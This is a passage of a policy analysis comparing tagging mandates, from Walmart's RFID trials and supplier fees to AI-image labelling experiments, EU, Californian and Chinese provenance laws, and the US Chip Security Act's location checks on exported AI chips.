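| Platform, at upload | Resizing, or deletion of all metadata | Stored manifest with a link, backed by a watermark and a fingerprint | Good for compression and resizing, with 69% of image copies recovered across all changes |
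| User who shares a screenshot | Convenience | None that works well | The best fingerprint recognised 18% |
| Person who wants to deceive viewers | To hide that AI made a picture | Evidence from outside the file | No soft binding reliably stops a determined attacker |
| Chip owner | Repair or retirement | Report of the serial number, with random inspection of removed chips | Untested, though data centres already handle such replacements routinely |
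| Smuggler | To hide a diverted chip | Signed reply from the chip itself, and hidden trackers in suspect shipments | Signed checks run daily on Nvidia's newest chips, but nobody has published a test of them in an audit; American authorities already use trackers |

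## Check that someone will act on the reading

A tag that reaches its reader intact pays for itself only if the reading changes what someone does. Walmart tried the same kind of tag in its own stores on ordinary cartons and on promotional displays. Staff filled more shelves because of the carton readings, but often did not act on the display readings.

### The Arkansas trial

In 2005 Walmart commissioned the University of Arkansas to find out whether tagging cases kept its shelves fuller. For *Does RFID Reduce Out of Stocks?*, Hardgrave, Waller and Miller (2005) picked 12 stores at random from the 104 that then had readers, all in the Dallas area. They matched these with 12 stores without readers in Texas and southern Oklahoma that had similar locations, floor space and sales. Each group had six Supercenters, three Neighborhood Market groceries and three traditional Walmarts.

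From 14 February to 12 September, an outside crew walked a fixed route through every store each day and scanned each empty shelf space. The researchers followed 4,554 products whose cases carried tags. Neither the crew nor the store staff knew which products these were.

Walmart's staff already refilled shelves from a "picklist" of goods to fetch from the back room. An employee made the list by walking the aisles and scanning the gaps with a handheld device. In the stores with readers, software also added a product to the list when sales at the till suggested that the shelf was running low and the readers had recorded a case in the back room. The employees who fetched the goods worked as before, but from a longer and more accurate list.

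The researchers left the automatic list off for the first eight weeks, switched it on in mid-April with a limit of ten products per department per day, and removed the limit in late June.

| Period | Average weekly out-of-stocks, stores with readers | Average weekly out-of-stocks, stores without |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic list | 474 | 408 |
| Limited list | 399 | 406 |
| Unlimited list | 352 | 387 |
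| Change over the trial | −26% | −5% |

Subtracting the improvement in the stores without readers leaves about 21 per cent attributable to the tags. The better-known figure of 16 per cent comes from the first version of the paper, which RFID Journal's *Report Shows How Wal-Mart Did It* (2005) summarised. One step in that version used more control stores than test stores, which exaggerated the improvement without tags. The researchers corrected this in June 2007. At 21 per cent, the supplier of ten million cases in the earlier example would break even at a tag price of about 14 cents instead of 10.7, still well below the 2005 price of 20 cents.

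Better management is unlikely to explain the difference between stores with and without readers. In the stores with readers, out-of-stocks of tagged products fell by about 5.1 a week, while those of similar untagged products fell by 1.2, almost the same pace as in the stores without readers.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Five of the 12 test stores stopped receiving tagged goods when Walmart rearranged its distribution centres, so the table covers only the other seven and their partners. The stores with readers also started with more gaps, which gave them more room to improve. The trial compared an automatic list with a handmade one, so some of the gain may have come from the automation. The researchers measured neither sales nor the cost of the readers. Walmart paid for the work, and the business school that did it is named after Walmart's founder, but the result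 would have been hard to bias because the trial had control stores and the crew didn't know which products were tagged.

### Which goods gained

A year later, the same researchers accounted for case size and shelf space. In *RFID's Impact on Out of Stocks* (2006), they call their first estimates intentionally conservative and put the reduction in out-of-stocks at 30 per cent for products that sell between 0.1 and 15 units a day.

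The University of Arkansas's *More Findings on Impact of RFID* reports a very uneven gain. Out-of-stocks fell by 62 per cent among products that sell 7 to 15 units a day, and by 20 to 36 per cent in each slower band down to one unit in ten days. The tags made no difference for products that sell even more slowly, because those seldom run out. The trial included too few products selling more than 15 units a day to show anything about them. Hardgrave guessed that staff already watch fast sellers such as milk and soft drinks constantly, whereas goods in the 7-to-15 band run out often, but not often enough for staff to keep watching them. If he is right, a reading helps most when the person who could act on it isn't already checking for the problem.

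Tom Gruen, who wrote a leading study of empty shelves, said that about a quarter of missing products are somewhere else in the store, according to *Can RFID Solve Out-of-Stocks?* (Roberti, 2007). A list of what to fetch from the back room can help only with those, so the average shop could expect a 30 per cent reduction only if better stock records also improved ordering. Gruen added that retailers had bought scanners, handheld computers and forecasting software for 15 years while the out-of-stock rate stayed at 8 per cent. As soon as a tool made their work easier, they used it to stock more products.

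Goyal, Hardgrave and colleagues (2016) later ran three field experiments with item tags at two large retailers, reported in *The effectiveness of RFID in backroom and sales floor inventory management*. Stock records and availability improved most for goods kept mainly on the sales floor, with no substantial gain for goods kept mainly in the back room.

### The displays that stayed in the back room

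Promotional displays looked like an even better use for tags. Tag readers recorded when a tagged display moved from the back room to the sales floor, and merchandise managers received an alert if it was late, according to RFID Update's *RFID Leader P&G Steps Back from Promotions Tracking* (2009). Dick Cantwell, a former Procter & Gamble executive, estimated that stores fully carried out promotions only 45 per cent of the time. An early pilot by Gillette, which Procter & Gamble later bought, raised sales by 28 per cent, according to Supply Chain Digest's *Despite Validating Substantial Benefits, Procter & Gamble Ends Current Tagging Effort* (2009).

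Procter & Gamble nevertheless pulled out in 2009, hinting that Walmart was not acting on the data. RFID Journal inferred that Walmart wanted Procter & Gamble to pay for the tags and also to hire people to visit stores and ask Walmart's employees to move the displays. The investment analyst Reik Read had also heard that the problem was Walmart's execution, not the technology. The other explanation is that the project's budget ran out, but that doesn't explain why nobody renewed a project with such good sales figures.

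Bill Bittner, a retail commentator, suggested in reply to Gilmore that the stores may have known all along that they were not putting the displays out, and that their real question was what to do with last week's merchandise. His guess explains the difference between the two projects well. An employee with a picklist carries a case to an existing gap, while an employee with a new display has to clear floor space first, at the request of a supplier who is not her boss.

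Two years earlier, The Wall Street Journal's *Wal-Mart's radio-tracked inventory hits static* (2007) had questioned the whole programme, saying that the system was less cost-efficient than Walmart had hoped and that suppliers were unhappy. Simon Langford, who ran the programme, answered in RFID Journal's *Wal-Mart, Suppliers Affirm RFID Benefits* (2007) that the aim was fuller shelves, not lower costs, and that Walmart had put its readers in stores because the return came sooner there. He said manual orders had fallen by 10 to 15 per cent in stores with readers, because staff had stopped reordering goods that were already in the back.

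That figure is the best part of his reply, since it measures something employees did differently. He also said Walmart sent readings to 600 suppliers within 30 minutes, which shows only that the data travelled quickly. Campbell Soup used the readings to find stores that had not put displays out, where sales could be 25 per cent lower, but it still had to work with Walmart to get the displays moved.

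### What viewers do with an AI label

Someone who sees a reading about a picture is usually scrolling through a feed and doesn't need to do anything with it. In February 2026, Microsoft's researchers posted an AI picture with Content Credentials on several platforms for *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026). LinkedIn showed its pin automatically. In the examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, viewers could see a label only if the person posting had chosen it.

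Many people don't notice labels. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency photograph or a nearly identical AI picture, each with or without a line stating its source. Afterwards, 51.6 per cent of those shown the AI picture with a label said it was AI-generated, compared with 45.8 per cent of those shown it without one. Crediting the photographer also made little difference, as 42.9 per cent took the credited photograph for AI, compared with 47.2 per cent for the uncredited one. Participants had time to notice the labels, since they spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average.

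Viewers who notice a label often read more into it than it means. One of Adena's participants concluded from the label under the picture that AI had written the whole article. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts and asked whether the events in the posts had happened. The label "AI-generated" lowered belief in AI pictures by 0.27 standard deviations, and the label "Misleading" lowered it by 0.28. An effect of that size moves an average viewer to about the 39th percentile of those who saw no label. Viewers evidently took both labels as a general caution, although the two wordings mean different things.

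American results are similar. *Labeling AI-generated media online*, by Wittenberg and colleagues, reports two experiments in which labels lowered belief in the pictures' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and willingness to share by 0.15 and 0.11.

All of Wittenberg's pictures were misleading, so less belief was always an improvement. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,354 people in the European Union and the United States each saw 24 posts that paired true or false claims with real or AI-made pictures. Participants rejected 84.9 per cent of false claims when the AI picture was labelled, and 82.1 per cent when it wasn't. But people who saw labels also rejected more true claims that came with AI pictures, and believed more false claims that came with real photographs.

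Overall, labels made participants slightly worse at telling true from false. Their sensitivity, a measure on which zero means guessing, fell from 0.47 to 0.41. For someone with no bias toward either answer, that is roughly a drop from 59 to 58 per cent correct. The loss is tiny, but supporters of labelling had hoped for a gain. A third group also relied on the labels, although one in three of the labels they saw was on the wrong picture.

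Labels also change how people judge unlabelled pictures. In Pawelczyk's experiment, people who had seen some labels trusted unlabelled pictures more, by 0.057 standard deviations. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (11,044 respondents) also finds that partial labelling makes unlabelled content seem more authentic. It finds too that labels make people less likely to believe and share a claim, even when the claim is true.

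Pawelczyk's figures allow a rough estimate of how many AI pictures need labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered an AI picture's rating by 0.091, while labels on other pictures raised an unlabelled picture's rating by 0.019. If both effects stayed constant, a platform would have to label about 17 per cent of AI pictures (0.019 ÷ 0.110) before viewers became more sceptical of AI pictures on average. The true threshold is probably lower, because fewer labels should cause less spillover and because the extra trust in this experiment went mainly to genuine photographs.

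Viewers' behaviour changes less than their opinions. In Adena's experiment, between 36.5 and 39.3 per cent signed up for the outlet's newsletter, whatever picture or label they saw. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested policy arguments on 1,601 Americans and found them as persuasive with an AI label as without one. *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust* (2026) tested videos and found that the label made them seem less authentic but did not directly change trust or sharing.

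These experiments tested a visible line of text. The photographer's credit in Adena's experiment was the closest any of them came to a signed record for a real photograph. They therefore give little idea of how much a valid manifest would lead people to believe a misleading picture.

### Who would answer an alert about a chip

If a chip licensed for Malaysia stops replying, or a landmark server's timing shows that the chip cannot be at its declared address, the server's operator learns first. With the present tool, that operator is Nvidia. Under the Chip Security Act, the exporter would have to notify the Commerce Department, and BIS would decide whether to question the owner, send an officer or open a criminal case.

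BIS is small for this work. In fiscal year 2025 it had a budget of a little under $200 million, fewer than 600 employees and about a dozen export control officers posted abroad. Those officers visit buyers and check the goods against the licence, normally with the host government's consent, but they have no power to search buildings or seize chips there. BIS can refuse further licences or put a company on a list that cuts it off from American technology, but it depends on local authorities, such as those in Singapore, to carry out a raid.

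Supporters argue that location reports would multiply the reach of this small staff by showing officers where to go. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that they would also deter smuggling, since a smuggler equipping a large data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. Critics think BIS could not keep up with the reports. In *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the agency lacks the scale, tools and reach to follow chips through global supply chains, and that technical signals cannot replace investigators. It wants BIS to post more staff in transshipment hubs. It also points out that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that does not report is weak evidence of smuggling.

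Which side is right depends largely on the number of false alarms. Suppose 2,000 data centres hold exported chips, 20 of them have diverted some, the location check flags 18 of those 20, and BIS can make 100 visits a year.

| Honest sites that raise a false alarm | Sites flagged | Diversions found in up to 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| No location check, visits at random | None | 1 |
| 1% | 38 | 18 |
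| 10% | 216 | 8 |
| 20% | 414 | 4 |
| 50% | 1,008 | 2 |

Even if half of all honest sites trigger false alarms, officers who choose among the flagged sites will find more violations than officers who choose sites at random. The critics' fear will come true if BIS has to investigate every alert, so it should be free to rank alerts and start with those in which many chips stop reporting at the same time.

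Visits are also slow. Smugglers can fly a server from Malaysia to southern China within days, so an officer who arrives weeks later may find an empty rack. BIS would then know which buyer to refuse next time, but the seller can act sooner by holding back the buyer's next delivery. Alerts should therefore go to BIS and the people who approve Nvidia's shipments at the same time.

The Foundation also supports the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay anonymous informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines BIS collects from their tips. An informant may know who arranged a diversion, which a ping can't show, but the same investigators would have to follow up the tips.

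### Three questions for any proposal

Anyone judging a tagging rule should ask who gets the reading, what that person must do, and how anyone else would know it was done.

| Scheme | Who gets the reading | What they must do | How anyone would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart's automatic picklist | Employee who already fetches stock | Bring out the listed case | Readers at the sales-floor door and the box crusher record the case |
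| Tagged promotional displays | Merchandise managers and the supplier | Persuade the store to clear space | Readers show whether the display has moved, but the supplier cannot give the staff orders |
| AI label in a feed | Viewer | Nothing in particular | Nobody checks |
| Signed photograph at a news agency | Picture editor | Open the record before publishing, and call the photographer if it fails | Editing system logs the check |
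| Nvidia's daily chip check | Chip's owner and Nvidia | Nvidia has not said what follows a failure | Nvidia publishes no count of failures or responses |
| Location alerts to BIS | Investigator | Rank the alert, then question, visit or refuse a licence | BIS could publish how many alerts it received and closed, and how long each took |

Retailers had an unusually good way to check whether staff had acted on a tag reading. Hardgrave and colleagues trace one case of goods that reached a store on the evening of 9 August 2006. It went out to the sales floor at 3:01 p.m. two days later, came back empty at 3:47 and reached the box crusher at 3:49. A manager could see from these readings that somebody had finished the job. A platform can measure whether people share labelled pictures less, but not whether they think harder about them.

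### What is likely to happen

AI labels on platforms will probably keep lowering belief in labelled pictures by about a quarter of a standard deviation, with little effect on what people share or buy. Larger effects are more likely among people whose job already includes checking pictures, such as picture editors, fact-checkers and the moderators who decide what a platform promotes. News agencies should therefore benefit more from Content Credentials than their readers do, at least for the next few years. A regulator that counted only labelled files would miss this difference.

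Location checks on chips will probably produce more alerts in their first year than BIS can investigate, especially if Congress adds only the ten employees that CBO assumes. The alerts should still help BIS and Nvidia decide whom to supply next, which will probably matter more than recovering chips. If BIS publishes the number of alerts it receives but not the number it closes, the most likely reason is a backlog.

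## Set the duty, the deadline and the penalty

Suppliers, social media platforms and chip exporters don't work for the people who want them to attach or keep tags, so a mandate has to specify which of them must act, by what date, and the penalty for failing. Walmart chose the suppliers and the dates in 2003, but it charged nobody for missing a date until 2008.

### Walmart's dates and their results

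Gilmore's timeline records most of the promises and many of the results.

| Announced | What was supposed to happen | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 2003 | Top 100 suppliers tag pallets and cases from January 2005 | Many, but not all, tagged some products for three Texas distribution centres |
| August 2003 | Every supplier tags by the end of 2006 | About 600 of 61,000 were tagging some goods in October 2007 |
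| June 2004 | Next 200 suppliers tag from January 2006 | Few did so in any meaningful way |
| June 2004 | Up to 13 distribution centres and 600 stores have readers by the end of 2005 | Five centres and more than 500 stores had them in October 2005 |
| September 2006 | Another 500 stores get readers by the end of January 2007, making 1,000 | About 1,300 stores had them by October 2008 |
| January 2008 | Sam's Club suppliers tag every unit sent to the DeSoto centre by October 2009 | Sam's Club put the date under review a year later |

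Walmart did best with its stores, where it bought and installed the readers itself, and worst with the deadlines that depended on suppliers. Control was only part of the reason, because Walmart also owned the distribution centres and stopped after equipping five. The return came sooner in stores, as Simon Langford said in 2007, and Walmart kept spending where it saw a return.

Walmart also lowered its targets without withdrawing the old ones. In October 2005 it said it expected 600 suppliers to be tagging by January 2007, about a hundredth of the number it had promised for almost the same date. Gilmore records no announcement that the goal had changed. A supplier could reasonably conclude that the next date would move too.

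Walmart did not penalize suppliers that missed a deadline, since it could not easily drop a leading brand over a missing tag. Gilmore describes the fee that Sam's Club announced in January 2008 as the first real penalty. It came four and a half years after the original order.

### From two dollars to twelve cents

Sam's Club told suppliers that from 1 February 2008 it would charge $2 for each untagged pallet sent to its DeSoto centre or to a store the centre served. The fee was due to reach its ceiling of $3 on 1 January 2009. That month Sam's Club cut it to 12 cents, its estimate of what it would cost to tag a pallet itself.

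The size of the fee determines which suppliers will tag. Suppose a supplier needs $15,000 of equipment that lasts five years, or $3,000 a year, and spends 30 cents per pallet on the tag and labour. These costs are assumptions, though the equipment figure is in line with what small suppliers faced in 2005.

| Pallets a year | Cost of tagging them | Fee at $2 | Fee at $3 | Fee at 12 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
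| 500 | $3,150 | $1,000 | $1,500 | $60 |
| 2,000 | $3,600 | $4,000 | $6,000 | $240 |
| 10,000 | $6,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $1,200 |

With a fee of $2 a pallet, this supplier saves money by tagging if it ships more than about 1,800 pallets a year. At $3, the threshold falls to about 1,100. A supplier below the threshold does better to pay the fee, so even the higher fee would have left some pallets untagged, and it would have cost small companies the most per dollar of sales.

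With a penalty of 12 cents per missing tag, no supplier with these costs should tag, however much it ships. Each additional tag costs 30 cents, so even a company that bought the equipment in 2008 would save money by leaving it idle. Suppliers that complied early had already lost money once, when Walmart refused first-generation tags in 2006.

The lower fee was still a better rule for pallets. Sam's Club wanted to track pallets inside its own buildings, and tags that its staff attached on arrival would do that. Suppliers that could tag a pallet for less than 12 cents would do so, and the others would pay Sam's Club to do it, so every pallet could be tagged at the lowest available cost. Sam's Club would lose only the supplier's record of the pallet before it arrived.

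This solution works only when the party that reads the tag could also attach it. A platform cannot mark an AI picture on the generator's behalf, because it would first have to know that the picture came from AI. The duty to mark pictures therefore has to fall on the maker of the generator, and the penalty has to exceed the cost of marking. Chips are more like pallets, because BIS could run the location check itself and bill any exporter that did not arrange an equally good one.

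### Article 50 of the European AI Act

Under Article 50, the maker of an AI system that generates content has the marking duty described earlier. A company or public body that uses such a system to make a deepfake must disclose that the picture, sound or video is artificial. It must also disclose when AI wrote a text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. These disclosure duties do not apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

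These rules took effect on 2 August 2026. New generators had to meet the marking duty at once, but legislators gave generators already on the market until 2 December. The European Commission had proposed delaying the duty for those generators until February 2027. Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU for companies* (2026) was therefore slightly too broad when it reported on 2 August that companies creating or using AI content had to label it clearly.

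The extra time was defensible because a company can build marking into a new product more easily than into one with millions of users, and four months is long enough to change software. Legislators also published the new date before the old one arrived, while Walmart's suppliers had to infer each delay from what Walmart stopped asking for.

The marking duty requires a technique that is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only as far as technically feasible, taking into account cost and the state of the art. A maker could correctly argue that no watermark survives every screenshot, but it could not plausibly argue that attaching a signed manifest is infeasible, because OpenAI and Google already do it. The duty exempts tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's input, so a program that brightens a photograph need not mark it.

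A voluntary code of practice is meant to make the qualification more specific. The Commission's first draft, from December 2025, was based on the view that no single technique is enough. Under that draft, companies that sign the code would combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark, keep marks already present in material their systems process, and forbid users to remove marks. Signing makes it easier for a company to show that it complies, but companies that refuse still have the legal duty.

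Article 50 does not ban removing marks or require platforms to keep them. The separate Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to society, and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure. That gives the Commission some leverage over a platform that ignores the marks, but less than an explicit duty to preserve them would.

A company that breaches Article 50 can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure when turnover exceeds €500 million. For small companies the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a firm with a turnover of €20 million risks at most €600,000.

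### California's duty on platforms

California's AI Transparency Act began in 2024 as a law for makers of AI generators. It covers makers whose systems are available in the state and have more than a million monthly users, and it applies to images, video and audio but not text. Each maker must put a hidden disclosure in its output that gives the company, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. It must also offer users a visible label and a free tool that detects content its system made. If it licenses the system to another company, the contract must require the licensee to keep the disclosures working.

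In October 2025, legislators amended the Act to postpone its start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the day the European rules began, and to add duties for two more groups in the chain.

From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must check the content they distribute for origin data that follows a widely adopted standard. The duty covers social networks, file-sharing services, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. Platforms must tell users when reliable data shows that a picture came from AI or from a camera, and let users inspect that data, which they may do by linking to a stored manifest. Where technically feasible, they must also avoid knowingly stripping the data.

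The word "knowingly" gives platforms a possible excuse, since their software often removes manifests without anyone deciding to. But a company that has read the law and still leaves the software unchanged would struggle to claim ignorance. The law also refers to widely adopted standards. Meta AI's photo metadata follows one from the IPTC, so the platforms that missed Meta AI's pictures in Indicator's audit will probably have to start reading that metadata.

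From 1 January 2028, camera and phone makers must build an origin record into new models sold in California. The record must be on by default, and owners must be able to turn it off. Publishers and camera makers have been waiting for each other, and a deadline for camera makers removes their reason to wait.

The amended Act also distinguishes data about the tool from data that could identify a person, and the platforms' display duty concerns the tool. That protects the documentary filmmaker described earlier better than a rule demanding every available record would. But users may still remove marks from their own files, and the Act does not forbid people to remove them from someone else's.

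The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The state's attorney general and local government lawyers can sue to collect it.

### China's labelling rules

China's rules bind more parties than either Western law. Four government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued them in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September 2025. A mandatory national standard sets out the label format. The agencies gave companies less than six months to comply, a third of the time between Walmart's announcement and its first deadline.

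Companies that generate content must attach two kinds of label. One is visible or audible, such as text on a picture or a spoken notice in a recording. The other, in the file's metadata, gives the type of content, a name or code for the company and a reference number. A user may ask for a file without the visible label, but the company must first explain the user's responsibilities and then keep a record for at least six months.

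Platforms have to check uploads for AI content. If the metadata marks a post as AI-made, the platform labels it as AI-made. If only the user declares it, the platform labels it as possibly AI-made. If there is no such metadata or declaration but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of generation, it labels the post as suspected AI content. The platform also adds its own details to the metadata. App stores have to ask whether an app generates content and check its labelling material, and users have to declare AI content when they post it.

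Unlike the European and Californian marking rules, these rules specify what a platform must do when a label is missing. But the third group is risky for honest photographers, because a detector's mistake labels a genuine picture "suspected".

China is also the only one of the three that bans maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, or supplying tools for doing so. Its rules set no fine of their own and leave penalties to the authorities under other laws, so a company cannot tell from them what the penalty for a breach would be.

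| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the generator | Must mark output, since 2 August 2026 (older systems 2 December) | Must mark output, since 2 August 2026 | Must mark output visibly and in metadata, since 1 September 2025 |
| Platform | No duty under Article 50 to read or keep marks | Must read, show and not knowingly strip origin data, from 1 January 2027 | Must check, label and add its own metadata |
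| Person posting | Professional users must disclose deepfakes | No duty | Must declare AI content |
| Ban on removal | None in the Act; the draft code asks signatories to forbid it | Covers platforms only | Covers everyone, if malicious |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | $5,000 per violation per day | Set by other laws |

California's platform duty is the most likely to change what viewers see, because platforms and their apps were the weakest links in the earlier illustration. Europe's rules apply mainly to generators. China's rules cover both generators and platforms, but they do not apply to the same pictures once somebody posts them on an American network.

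### How the Chip Security Act changed

The American chip bill originally set a short deadline and one kind of duty, and legislators have since loosened both. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, quotes the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. Huizenga's amendment followed in June.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
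|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first checks | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| What a check must establish | Where the chip is | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" | Same as March |
| Kind of check | Location verification | Commerce Department chooses inspection, owner's statement, ping or another method | Same as March |
| Limit on the duty | Techniques feasible at enactment | Feasible techniques, "to the maximum extent practicable" | Feasible techniques, consistent with the department's own recommendations |
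| Reports of diversion or tampering | Compulsory, within 180 days | Compulsory, within a year | The final rule "may" include them |
| Stronger checks later | Compulsory if the department finds them appropriate, within three years | Optional, within four years | Optional, within four years |

Rehman blames industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, for the longer deadline. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, replaces 180 days with one year. The trade associations sent their joint letter to the committee six days later, so the letter cannot have caused the change, though private lobbying may have.

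The one-year deadline is easier to defend than the other changes, because a 180-day limit would have given BIS no time for a trial. If the president signs the bill in late December 2026, the June version would have the department report its preferred methods to Congress in July 2027, propose regulations in September and issue the final rule by December. The seven months before the report are still too short for the year-long regional trial that would show how pings behave near a border, but the department could start one at once and use the early results.

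A more important change narrows what the check has to prove. In the May version, licence holders had to report credible information that a chip was somewhere other than its licensed location or with a different user. The later versions cover only destinations of concern, defined as countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and any others the Commerce Secretary adds. A chip that moves from a licensed data centre in Malaysia to an unknown customer in Thailand would have triggered a report under the May 2025 version but need not trigger one under the later wording, even though such a move is often the step before China. The narrower requirement does, though, suit the limited accuracy of pings.

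Under the June version, the Secretary could demand information from anyone involved in the design, manufacture, sale, distribution, physical security or licensed transfer of an exported chip, not only the licence holder, but companies that only manufacture chips to another firm's design are exempt. The bill covers only data-centre chips outside the United States and does not instruct the Secretary to require new hardware. It allows the department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, which an inspector needs to notice that a chip is missing. Rehman argues that the department should have to keep one.

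### What the industry said in public and in private

On 3 March 2026, three weeks before the committee voted, John Neuffer, who runs the Semiconductor Industry Association, objected to "blanket mandates" for mechanisms on the chip itself. The *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), which contains his objections, also raised the doubts about feasibility and foreign trust described earlier. The previous summer, trade associations had asked Congress not to legislate until NIST, the government's standards institute, had studied the options.

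The later wording answers part of this. An inspection or an owner's statement puts nothing on the chip, and the Secretary may set different requirements for different regions and companies, so the mandate need not be uniform. The warning about trust is harder to test until foreign buyers have to choose. According to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, six companies wrote to congressional leaders predicting the opposite, with faster export approvals and larger sales.

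Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor, says Nvidia was more relaxed in private than its trade association was in public. He told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had helped him with technical questions and treated the bill's safeguards as plainly feasible for the company. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about it, according to Newsroom America. Foster also said he had not asked them why the company was not adopting such tools voluntarily.

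Foster wants the bill to pass, but his account agrees with the other evidence of feasibility above. The association's phrase "potentially infeasible" therefore poorly describes what the largest designer can do, though it may be fairer for members with less money and fewer engineers.

Foster plans a stricter bill for the new year. An operator would need a licence to run advanced chips, and a system would check the licence before a chip could connect. The bill would move the duty from the exporter to the owner and stop an unlicensed chip from working normally, which Huizenga's version does not require.

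### The defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act on 26 March, as it announced in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The Act's sponsors then tried to attach it to the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

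The last approval that House and Senate leaders needed was from Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. On 3 December 2026 he signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported the next day that the leaders had already agreed to include the Act and two other export-control bills in the defence act for fiscal year 2027.

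Faisal describes the Act as directing the Commerce Department to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring" for advanced chips shipped abroad. The "or" suggests that the choice among kinds of check survived the negotiations and that pings are not compulsory. But Faisal wrote before congressional leaders released the text, so his summary is not a reliable guide to the details. Companies that must comply should check the enacted version for the deadline, the reporting duty and the waiver, which were all changed or added during drafting.

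### What a breach costs

A company that considers only money will comply when compliance costs less than the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. The next table applies this test to the retail and AI rules. It covers one year for each party and uses the largest penalty and some assumed costs. The platform and the generator maker each spend 2 million dollars or euros on engineers. The generator maker has a turnover of €1 billion. The exporter ships 1,000 chips at $35,000 each and pays $12.50 a chip for pings, the highest estimate given earlier.

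| Party | Cost of complying | Largest penalty | Chance of being caught at which complying becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam's Club supplier with 10,000 pallets, 2008 | $6,000 | $20,000 | 30% |
| The same supplier, 2009 | $6,000 | $1,200 | None is high enough |
| Large platform in California, from 2027 | $2 million | $1.8 million | None is high enough |
| Maker of a generator in the European Union | €2 million | €30 million | 7% |
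| American chip exporter | $12,500 | $70 million | 0.02% |

California's figure assumes one violation a day per platform, or 365 a year at $5,000 each. If a court counted every unlabelled picture as a violation, the penalty would be far larger. Legislators could remove the doubt by stating how to count violations. Until they or a court do, the penalty alone gives a large platform little reason to comply, so compliance will depend on its lawyers' caution and its concern for its reputation.

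Europe's maximum fine is high enough to matter, but authorities seldom impose it. If the likely fine were a tenth of the maximum, the company would need to expect a 67 per cent chance of being caught before complying saved it money. At least with generators, a regulator can easily detect violations by making a picture with the public version of a product and checking the file for a mark.

The chip penalties are much larger because Huizenga's version treats a breach as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law the civil penalty can reach $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A person who breaks the law wilfully can face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million criminal fine. BIS can also bar a company from exporting, which would hurt Nvidia more than any fine.

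Such penalties will make established exporters install whatever check the rule requires, but will not deter a shell company that plans to vanish before BIS can collect. The duty should therefore fall mainly on designers and large exporters, which have assets and future sales to lose and can impose the same duty on their buyers by contract.

### Who can waive the duty

Walmart could abandon its order without telling anyone, and no law required its executives to explain. Sam's Club changed its fee and its dates by sending suppliers a letter. A private buyer can correct a mistake quickly this way, as Sam's Club did with its fee, but its suppliers have reason to doubt every date it sets.

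Changing a statute takes more people than changing a retailer's mandate, and it leaves a public record. The European Parliament and the member states' governments both had to agree to the four-month delay in the marking duty, and California's legislature had to vote for its seven-month delay. The US Defense Department could drop its tagging clause by regulation, but it had to publish a notice first. These procedures did not prevent delay, but they made each new date as binding as the old one, unlike Walmart's new dates.

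The May 2025 chip bill had no waiver. Huizenga's version lets the Commerce Secretary waive any requirement after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. The Commerce Secretary would have to determine that the checks unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security. The Secretary would also have to find that existing export powers have failed to deal with large volumes of foreign chips not subject to the same rules. Congress must receive written notice, with a detailed quantitative analysis, at least 30 days before a waiver.

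Courts would do little to check that decision. The amendment carries over a section of the 2018 law that exempts export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge agency decisions. It also carries over the confidentiality rules for export information, so BIS could withhold much of what companies report. Congress would have to ask for the results itself, and it should ask for error rates by country, which don't reveal any company's secrets.

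Chip companies would push for a waiver, and the White House could be sympathetic. In 2025, according to Faisal, Nvidia lobbied with White House backing to remove another export measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence bill. A formal waiver is still the least likely way for the duty to weaken, because it requires a public finding that would be hard to support while foreign chips are scarce.

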